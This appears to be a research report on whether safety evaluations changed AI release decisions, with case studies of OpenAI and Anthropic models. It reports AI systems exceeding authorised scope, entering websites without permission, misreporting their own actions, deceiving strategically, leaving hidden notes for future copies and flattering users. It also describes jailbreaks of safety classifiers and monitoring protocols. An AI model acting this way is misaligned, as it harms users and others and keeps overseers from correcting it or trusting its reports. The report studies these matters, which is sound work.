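None of this research is about a company deciding whether to release its own product. Almost all the evidence is about public bodies, and the experiments tested whether organisations would adopt a cheap improvement. An AI developer with a bad test result may instead have to give up something such as a launch date, a feature or revenue. Some of the findings probably still apply because they depend on how people and organisations handle information in general, but others depend on conditions that AI companies don't share.

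The finding about existing routines is among the most likely to apply to AI developers. If Larch already runs a filter on biology questions, its engineers can respond to a worrying result by tightening the filter. If it has no filter, someone has to design one, find the computing power for it and decide who will maintain it. Evaluations therefore probably change the settings of existing safeguards more often than they lead to new kinds of safeguard.

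Inertia may also be more dangerous in an AI company. A US city that did nothing after a trial only missed out on a slightly better letter, whereas a developer that does nothing about a test result before a scheduled launch ends up releasing the model. A safety framework that halts a release once a model crosses a capability threshold is meant to reverse this default, so that the release goes ahead only if someone acts. That only works if leaders treat the framework as binding, and at OpenAI they can overrule their advisers.

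A surprising result is also likely to face more scrutiny than a reassuring one. Executives who have planned a launch are more like the managers in the older studies, whose own programmes were being evaluated, than the Brazilian officials, who were judging other people's. The older studies are therefore closer to the situation of AI developers, although they are weaker as research. Judging by Ledermann's results, approval from outside experts may not be enough, because the people who make the decision have to find the test convincing themselves. This also means that a poor test can do harm if it gives them the results they hoped for.

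Existing pressure to act probably matters too. In the Swiss cases, officials mostly acted on evaluations when they already knew something was wrong. By the same logic, a test that finds a model breaking out of its isolated environment should have more effect on a company that has just had such an incident than on one that regards the problem as theoretical.

Involving users more closely in evaluations is less certain to help. In public programmes, it seems to make results more relevant and users more willing to act on them. But Cousins and Leithwood warned that users who take part in an evaluation could also co-opt it, making the evaluator less objective. The danger is greater when the user stands to earn a lot from a favourable result.

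The largest gap in this research is that it doesn't address competition. A developer that delays a model might lose customers, investors and staff, whereas a school district that postpones a new curriculum doesn't quickly lose pupils to a rival. The developer's leaders may also tell themselves that a less careful company will release something similar anyway. Developers may also have to decide faster. Ledermann looked for decisions that officials made within about six months of an evaluation, but a developer may have only weeks between the last tests and the launch.

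The few studies of firms that DellaVigna and colleagues list give little support to the idea that companies act on evidence faster than governments, even though ignoring it costs companies money. In 2010, Cho and Rust reported that none of the ten sites they studied at a US car rental firm had adopted prices that varied with a car's age. Atkin and colleagues worked with 132 football makers in Pakistan, and only 14% took up a more efficient production method on any scale. Bloom and colleagues found more lasting change in Indian textile plants, which were using 46% of 38 standard management practices nine years after consultants had introduced them.

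These firms turned down or slowly gave up changes that experts thought would make them more efficient. By contrast, acting on a bad safety evaluation usually makes a product later, more expensive or less useful to customers, at least in the short run. A developer may have other reasons to act, including fear of lawsuits, regulators and a public disaster, but the research on evaluation use contains almost no evidence about how strongly those reasons affect launch decisions.

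## When have results stopped or delayed a release?

The research on public programmes does not settle whether a company will hold back its own product because of a bad test result. Only a few public cases address this question, and the two best documented both involve OpenAI. In August 2026, the company slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability, then released it on 3 September. On 28 September, it shelved an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it was honest about its own actions and stayed within its assigned task.

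### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

In early August, OpenAI's tests showed a large improvement in Astra's coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. It had rated its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

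OpenAI spent the next few weeks gathering more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, Astra succeeded in 42.4% of tasks and Sol in 30.3%, according to OpenAI. Neither test could settle the question, because both use flaws that are already known.

Experts got stronger evidence by having Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a web file. The attack broke out of the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

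By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. Outsiders can't tell from these examples whether Astra could do the same to "many" systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI had good reason not to exaggerate, because the rating obliged it to add safeguards that used computing power and inconvenienced its customers, though a reputation for powerful models may also help a company's sales.

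### What OpenAI paused, and why

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, not all of them because of Astra. In July, before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra, some of its other models had compromised Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes most of the summer's pauses, and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports a later one in September. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards.

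| What OpenAI paused | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From immediately after the July incident; OpenAI restored a limited route for running code "fairly quickly" | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, including some training for Astra | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident; on 18 August, OpenAI also mentioned the Astra finding |
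| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Longer; OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August | The need for safer training environments |
| Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, until each piece of work complied | The Astra finding |
| Training of its most advanced models | From the week before 28 September, until it was confident in additional safeguards | Agents exceeding their instructions, including on government websites |

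OpenAI's two-week pause is weak evidence that a safety evaluation changed anything, because the company's post of 1 September tied the pause to the Hugging Face incident alone. The slowdown also seems to have begun before the Astra finding. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* places the conference earlier in the week of the announcement.

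The measures that applied specifically to Astra are better evidence. Before 7 August, OpenAI required its new monitoring for training and evaluations that involved tools, and after that date for any use of Astra with tools inside the company. If the monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 18 August, a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

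### What changed before the release

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. In that time, it strengthened the model's training to refuse harmful hacking requests. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky, and extended its monitoring of those users to catch misuse spread over several conversations. It encrypted saved versions of the model to make them harder to steal, and gave the public version a monitoring system like the one it used on its own staff's work.

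Tests of how Astra behaved without a malicious user were mostly reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, but this did not delay the release.

Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported that the version that went on sale could review code for security flaws and fix them, but refused to write demonstration attacks. Business customers in OpenAI's Daybreak security programme got it on 3 September. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the next few days.

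Limiting the full hacking abilities to a few partners had a commercial cost. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity as an essential source of income and wanted its new head of revenue to focus on selling it. Axios reported that the company also acknowledged to reporters that the limits would hinder some organisations trying to repair their own systems.

### Did the finding delay GPT-6 Astra?

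OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders can't say how late the 3 September launch was. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government that it planned to delay the release. After the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that meeting the safety standards had taken "some extra time". Both statements came after the finding, and neither gives the original date.

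There is much better evidence of what OpenAI had planned to do if it got such a result. Its 2025 framework, written more than a year before the result, required safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

The result and its timing are unusually well documented because OpenAI announced its conclusion within a day of reaching it. Outsiders could also check some of what OpenAI did next, since customers could see what the model refused to do and security researchers could try to get around those refusals. The public has little evidence of the pauses inside the company beyond OpenAI's own statements.

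The Hugging Face incident is the main alternative to evaluation results as an explanation for Astra's delay. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about building more powerful models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). OpenAI would probably have improved its isolation and monitoring even if Astra had scored badly on every hacking test.

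But the incident does not explain the limits on what customers could do. The models involved had been running without OpenAI's normal safeguards, nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, so it had little reason to restrict customers' hacking requests in response. It did have a strong reason to restrict them after finding that Astra could break into a well-protected browser.

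The finding probably directly changed who could use Astra's hacking abilities and how OpenAI's staff could work with the model. How much of the delay it caused is less clear, because OpenAI was rebuilding its research systems at the same time.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, went on sale. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had abandoned plans to release the new model in October. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

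*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together because if an agent takes an action its user never approved and omits it from its report, the user may not find out until something breaks.

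The problem was closely connected to the improvement expected from the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says people expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Jain told reporters that the model had become more persistent, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but one that gets past every obstacle will sometimes bypass a deliberate restriction. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain described the choice as one between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness".

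OpenAI's public explanation left out most of what outsiders need to judge the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that the company had not publicly defined what staying within scope means. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. How badly the model failed is also unclear. Jain's comment that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests it failed narrowly, but Ray reports that Jain described high levels of deception.

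### Did the results stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

The evidence that a release was planned is stronger here than for GPT-6 Astra, because there was a launch month. The month became public only with the news of the cancellation, but the Wall Street Journal reported it, and OpenAI did not dispute it when confirming the cancellation.

OpenAI's commitments about what it would do after a bad result were weaker. Its framework sets capability thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research, but none for honesty. On 1 September, OpenAI had written that models with Astra's hacking abilities needed a very high standard of alignment, since one that misbehaved could do serious damage even without a malicious user. An update to Astra would presumably have had to meet the same standard. But OpenAI had not published a passing mark for either evaluation, so nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision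 from the scores.

The public does not know when OpenAI's leaders saw the results, but what they did afterwards is clear. The Associated Press described it as a delay to version 6.1, while most other news organisations called it a cancellation. OpenAI's next Astra release was GPT-6.2, so "cancellation" turned out to be more accurate.

OpenAI had other reasons to want to look careful that week. It had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and had paused training of its most advanced models. Kobie lists the US Securities and Exchange Commission and an Australian health statistics site among the sites entered, and mentions a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. AI executives were due to meet President Trump on 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman was due to open OpenAI's developer conference that same day, and had joined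 other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

A company could gain from announcing that it had held back a model for safety reasons. If OpenAI had dropped the model for another reason, such as the expense of running it, and then blamed the tests, this would be symbolic use. No public evidence points to another reason. The announcement was also not entirely flattering, since OpenAI had to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the one customers were already using. The Wall Street Journal had the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which is slight evidence against a planned publicity exercise, although companies sometimes pass such stories to newspapers.

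The incidents more likely made the test results harder to dismiss. An evaluation of authorised scope is meant to predict failures such as entering a government website without permission. OpenAI's leaders had spent the previous week dealing with real examples, and they might have taken the same scores less seriously six months earlier. Similarly, the Swiss aid officials acted on evaluations when they already knew something was wrong. The pause in training may also have made it harder to repair the model in time for October, though OpenAI has not given this as a reason.

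OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding the model back. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only a week before. It could still launch new products, and on 29 September it added a description of "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to that model's system card. Giving up so little may explain why two bad results were enough, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose this particular model to hold back. Stopping GPT-6 Astra itself in late August, after weeks of delay and with only GPT-5.6 Sol to sell, would have been a much harder decision.

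The evaluations probably stopped the release. The release had a planned launch month, OpenAI's stated reason fits its actions, and the rival explanations mostly account for why OpenAI took the results seriously. But this conclusion relies heavily on statements by one company executive, without the scores needed to check them.

### What followed in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price of using it by 20%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model, so it had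 not held back the whole 6.1 generation.

Customers who had expected an upgrade in October therefore waited only a few more weeks and got a cheaper model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) noted that the new version also had stricter safeguards against hacking, which OpenAI warned could obstruct some security research.

A quick replacement does not prove that OpenAI solved the problem. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault does not necessarily remove the fault's cause. The most convincing evidence would be results for versions 6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same two evaluations, along with results on new tasks that OpenAI had not used in training.

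The July incident had longer-lasting effects than either test result. On 18 November, OpenAI announced that it now monitored its models across most internal and external uses. It had learned from the incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### The open-weight model of 2025

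OpenAI had postponed a release for safety testing once before, in 2025, when it was preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman first delayed the launch in June, saying that researchers had made an unexpected advance that would be worth waiting for. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he delayed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He added that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public.

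OpenAI released the model on 5 August as gpt-oss, in two sizes. Before the release, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker could do with the weights. The altered model still did not reach the High threshold in either area, and OpenAI went ahead.

OpenAI delayed this launch to get results, but the case is not a good example of a bad result delaying a launch. Altman said that the launch had been due the next week. He mentioned no worrying score in July, and the results that OpenAI later published were reassuring, but it is unclear what the company had found when it delayed the launch.

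OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for the second postponement. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a strong open-weight model called Kimi K2 the same day, and OpenAI may have wanted time to compare it with its own model. No evidence shows that it did, but Altman had postponed OpenAI's model a month earlier to improve the product, so a safety explanation for the second delay depends on trusting Altman's statement.

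### What the cases have in common

In all three cases, OpenAI ran and interpreted the decisive tests or reviews itself and announced its own decisions. There is no public evidence that a third-party evaluator's finding determined any of them. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing Astra, but it had already begun to slow its work on the model.

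The delays were short, and each ended with a release. GPT-6 Astra came out within four weeks of the first warning, and the open-weight model about three weeks after its planned date. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra but had a successor on sale in less than two months. In August 2026 and July 2025, the company also knew what work remained before release, either adding safeguards or finishing tests. These cases don't show what a developer would do about a fault that might take a year to fix.

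OpenAI also had other products to sell while it waited. GPT-5.6 Sol was available in August and GPT-6 Astra in October. The open-weight model was free to download, so delaying it did not directly cost OpenAI any sales. The choice would be different for a smaller company whose survival depended on its next model, or for a developer whose rivals had already overtaken its older products.

These three cases are the ones that became public. Axios described the slowdown over Astra as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. If a developer quietly drops a model that fails its tests, outsiders may never learn that the model existed, so nobody can use these cases to work out how often bad results stop releases.

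## When have results changed how a model was released?

After a bad result, a developer can also release a model on different terms. For example, OpenAI gave only a few partners access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities and sold everyone else a more restricted version. Anthropic had gone further five months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to organisations that would use it to secure software. Two months after that, it sold the public a similar model with new safeguards.

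### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw during training that Mythos Preview was likely to be unusually capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

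The results that mattered for the release came from hacking tests. In one, Anthropic gave models crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147. The models had to turn a crash into an attack that could read a secret file. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

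That figure comes from a test that left out the browser's sandbox and several other defences, and nearly every successful attack used the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those bugs, but the test shows more about how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit a good bug than about how many bugs it could exploit.

The model's results on real software were more alarming. Over a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the maintainers had since patched this flaw and the others it described. These patches gave outsiders good reason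 to believe at least part of the finding.

An outside partner also tested an early snapshot. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, which no other leading model had done. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. The partner concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks without help. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests don't show how the model would do against a well-run security team.

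### Who got the model

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and to more than 40 other organisations. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The terms limited use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

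Anthropic relied on choosing users carefully, because it could not block dangerous requests without also blocking the work it wanted those users to do. It ran classifiers, which are separate systems that look for signs of misuse, and sorted suspicious requests into three groups. The first covers uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms. The second covers uses that can be innocent but are dangerous if the user is malicious, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. The third covers uses that are usually harmless, such as searching for flaws. For the Glasswing partners, the classifiers only monitored these requests. Anthropic planned to block the first group and much of the second in any model with strong hacking skills that it sold to the public.

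On 2 June, the company gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic also predicted that many other AI companies would have models this capable within 6 to 12 months. The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start at best. In April, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) had raised the possibility that the real risks were "already out there".

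### The version for the public

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards on hacking. Mythos 5 was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview on most of Anthropic's tests, so the company had not dealt with the hacking risk by weakening the underlying model.

In Fable 5's safeguards, a small detector reads the model's internal activity and flags suspicious requests, and a second AI system then helps decide whether to block them. If the safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A hacker who triggers the safeguards should therefore get no more help than Opus 4.8 already gave.

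Anthropic tested this with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task and could start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most or all hacking tasks, though two attempts succeeded on individual tasks. Anthropic cautioned that contest participants had attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5, and could not fully automate their attacks.

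The safeguards inconvenienced some customers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had made them stricter than ideal to release the model quickly. Opus 4.8 answered most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions, but biologists would have encountered them much more often than most people.

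On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later, it described Fable 5's safeguards as robust enough. This may partly be because the earlier post called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic then settled for imprecise ones. That doesn't explain why it had become so much more confident about their strength. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company's head of product attributed the release to greater confidence in the safeguards, but this is the company's own explanation.

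### Did the tests cause the restriction?

Anthropic wrote that it had restricted Mythos Preview "based on these findings", referring to the model's hacking results. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that the restriction closely matched the results. The company limited partners to security work and chose organisations whose software many others depend on. When it later sold a similar model to the public, it blocked hacking requests but allowed most other uses.

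There is less evidence of what Anthropic would have done otherwise. It had not announced a launch date for Mythos Preview. But it usually sold its best models to the public, and it had never before published a system card for a model without making that model generally available, which suggests that something unusual had changed its plans. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, as Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote, so nobody could have predicted the decision by reading the policy. Anthropic's main findings under the policy were about chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and AI that speeds up research, and it judged the risk of catastrophe to be low.

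A shortage of computing power could also have encouraged Anthropic to limit access. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests that it was expensive to run. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge separately until it had enough capacity. But if Anthropic had only been short of computing power, it could have raised the price or set a quota, and it would have had little reason to ban partners from using Mythos Preview for anything except security.

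Publicity is another possible motive. A model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and Glasswing gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to it. Anthropic may also have wanted to prevent distillation, in which rivals copy a model by training on its answers, since it later gave Fable 5 a classifier to stop this. Either motive could have made the decision easier without leaving much trace in public documents.

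The tests probably determined how access was restricted, including who got it and what they could do with the model. It is less certain that Anthropic would have sold the model to everyone in April without them. Its later conduct is easier to judge. In April it said that a general release of models this capable would need better safeguards, and in June it released one with much stronger safeguards than its predecessors had. By October, restricted access had become a standing arrangement, with three levels that security professionals could apply for.

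### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

A year before Mythos, Anthropic published a much harsher outside assessment. At Anthropic's request, Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage-related behaviour and advised against deploying that snapshot, as Fortune (2025) reported when the model came out in May 2025.

Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people strategically more often than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Many of its tests also put the model in artificial situations and told it to pursue a goal at all costs. Even so, Apollo advised against using the snapshot inside or outside the company.

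In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic agreed that the snapshot had a serious fault and wrote that it had found similar behaviour in its own tests. It thought the model was too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a business uses to set up a model for its customers. This was partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent it. The company trained the model further, tested later snapshots itself, and was convinced that the problem had largely gone.

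Apollo, an outside evaluator, judged the snapshot unsafe but did not test the final model, so the public has only the developer's word that the released model was safe. Another round of tests would have been especially useful because a model can learn to behave well in familiar tests without losing the underlying tendency to misbehave.

It is also unclear how much Apollo's advice changed. Before Apollo reported, Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour and prepared the missing training examples. It may already have planned the repair, and might well have made it without Apollo, so the case fails the first question of the strict test of instrumental use. Apollo's report may still have made the repair more urgent or more thorough.

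Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4, not the snapshot Apollo had warned about, so it did not simply ignore the advice. It also published Apollo's verdict when it could have kept it private, which makes its account of the finding more credible. It released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a separate precaution against weapons misuse, not in response to Apollo.

### Weaknesses that government testers found

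UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also found flaws that developers then fixed. Most of the public detail comes from the developers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes, and in 2026 Anthropic included UK AISI's findings on Fable 5 in its system card.

| What the institutes tested | Finding | What the developer did | Outside confirmation |
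|---|---|---|---|
| Early versions of Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse, 2025 | Testers got past them with false claims, such as that a human had already approved the content | Anthropic patched the weakness | None in Anthropic's account |
| The same classifiers | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them | Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards to deal with this whole type of attack | None in Anthropic's account |
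| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses | OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement of its rules and the training of its classifiers | UK AISI tested repeatedly, but OpenAI's account gives no final result |
| ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, 2025 | CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker take over the agent's session | OpenAI fixed them within one business day | None in OpenAI's account |
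| The launch version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards, 2026 | UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on single questions, then partly extended it to longer tasks | Anthropic released the model and promised further improvements | Not applicable, as Anthropic described no specific repair |

The ChatGPT Agent case, in which OpenAI acted on an outside report from CAISI, is the clearest example of a finding that led to a quick repair. But CAISI found the flaws after the product was already on sale, so the case doesn't show that the report changed the terms of the launch.

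The redesign of Anthropic's classifiers is better evidence of influence before a release. If Anthropic had only wanted to show that it had responded, it could have blocked just the trick the testers used. Changing the design took more work and should also stop attacks the testers hadn't thought of. But Anthropic had invited the institutes to help improve unfinished safeguards, so it presumably expected to change something.

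UK AISI was still testing Fable 5 when the model went on sale. Within a few hours of testing, the institute found a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. It told Anthropic that these were interim results from a short testing window, and that it was working on changes that might get further.

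Anthropic did not regard UK AISI's partial success against the safeguards after a few days as a reason to delay the launch. It had expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be perfect. UK AISI's result did not clearly meet or miss that standard, and the safeguards had held up well in other tests. After the launch and a further finding from outside the company, Anthropic updated the safeguards and agreed to more testing with the US government before future releases.

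Outsiders rarely confirm a repair before launch. In 2026, for example, UK AISI could not verify OpenAI's final repair to GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain part of the problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside testers who see confidential information usually work under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers could publish whether the same testers could still break the repaired version without revealing the details of the jailbreak, which they have good reason to keep secret.

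### Do developers only accept cheap repairs?

One reading of this record is that the tests are meant to find faults so that developers can repair them. In 1967, the philosopher Michael Scriven, who helped found programme evaluation, distinguished formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they are still working on it, from summative evaluation, which judges the finished product. By the formative standard, Anthropic made proper use of the institutes' attacks on its early classifiers. On this reading, cancelling a release would achieve nothing if the developer had really fixed the faults that testers found.

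A skeptic could point out that most of these repairs took little effort. OpenAI needed one business day to fix ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic already had the training examples that Claude Opus 4 was missing. With Fable 5, it broadened its safeguards to release the model sooner, but did not wait for UK AISI to finish. On this view, developers welcome results that show them what to adjust and find reasons to discount those that would stop a launch. The letter trials in US cities offer some support, since existing routines seemed to matter more than how well a new letter had worked.

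Mythos Preview is the best evidence against the suspicious reading. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its most capable model, even though its safety framework did not require it to. It still had older models to sell, and it gained publicity and useful partners, so it may have lost less than it seems. But delaying those sales was a much larger concession than adjusting a filter. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also counts against the idea that developers never accept a result that stops a launch.

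Counting published repairs won't show which reading is right, because we would expect many under either one. A repaired fault makes the developer look responsible and the tester look useful, so both have reason to publicise it. Both have less to gain from announcing that the developer released a model despite a serious fault the tester had found.

It would be more informative to compare equally serious faults when one is much harder to fix than the other. Suppose that before a launch, testers show Larch, the hypothetical developer, two ways a novice could get serious help with making a toxin. Larch can fix one by adjusting a filter that afternoon, but the other requires four months of retraining. If Larch fixes the first and launches with the second, the difficulty of the fix determined its decision. If it waits four months, or restricts the model to users it trusts in the meantime, the seriousness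 of the fault did. A pattern across many launches would be stronger evidence than a single case, which could be explained away.

Repeat tests would also help. A developer that cares about the repair itself should be willing to let the same testers attack the final configuration, with a pass mark set beforehand and enough time for failures to emerge. The most convincing case would be a repair that failed this test and led the developer to delay the launch. It would also help to know which tests developers decline to commission, since a company can avoid an unwelcome result by not having the test done.

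Most of this evidence exists only inside the companies, in lists of faults, estimates of repair time and messages about launch dates. Brundage and colleagues propose letting independent auditors see such records and interview staff. They recommend starting with the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and soon giving auditors deeper access at the leading developers. They think audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible.

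## When were models released despite warning results?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had doubts. Their warning was vague, and the other results were good. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and has published an unusually frank account of the release. Sixteen months after the GPT-4o update, it released GPT-6 Astra after much more precise adverse findings, some of them from a government institute.

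### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals are scores used in training to make a model more likely to give highly rated answers. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the model from being sycophantic, or too eager to please.

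Before launch, the update went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
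| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time. The expert testers didn't name it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The update had good scores, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

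OpenAI rolled out the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them were asking it for deeply personal advice.

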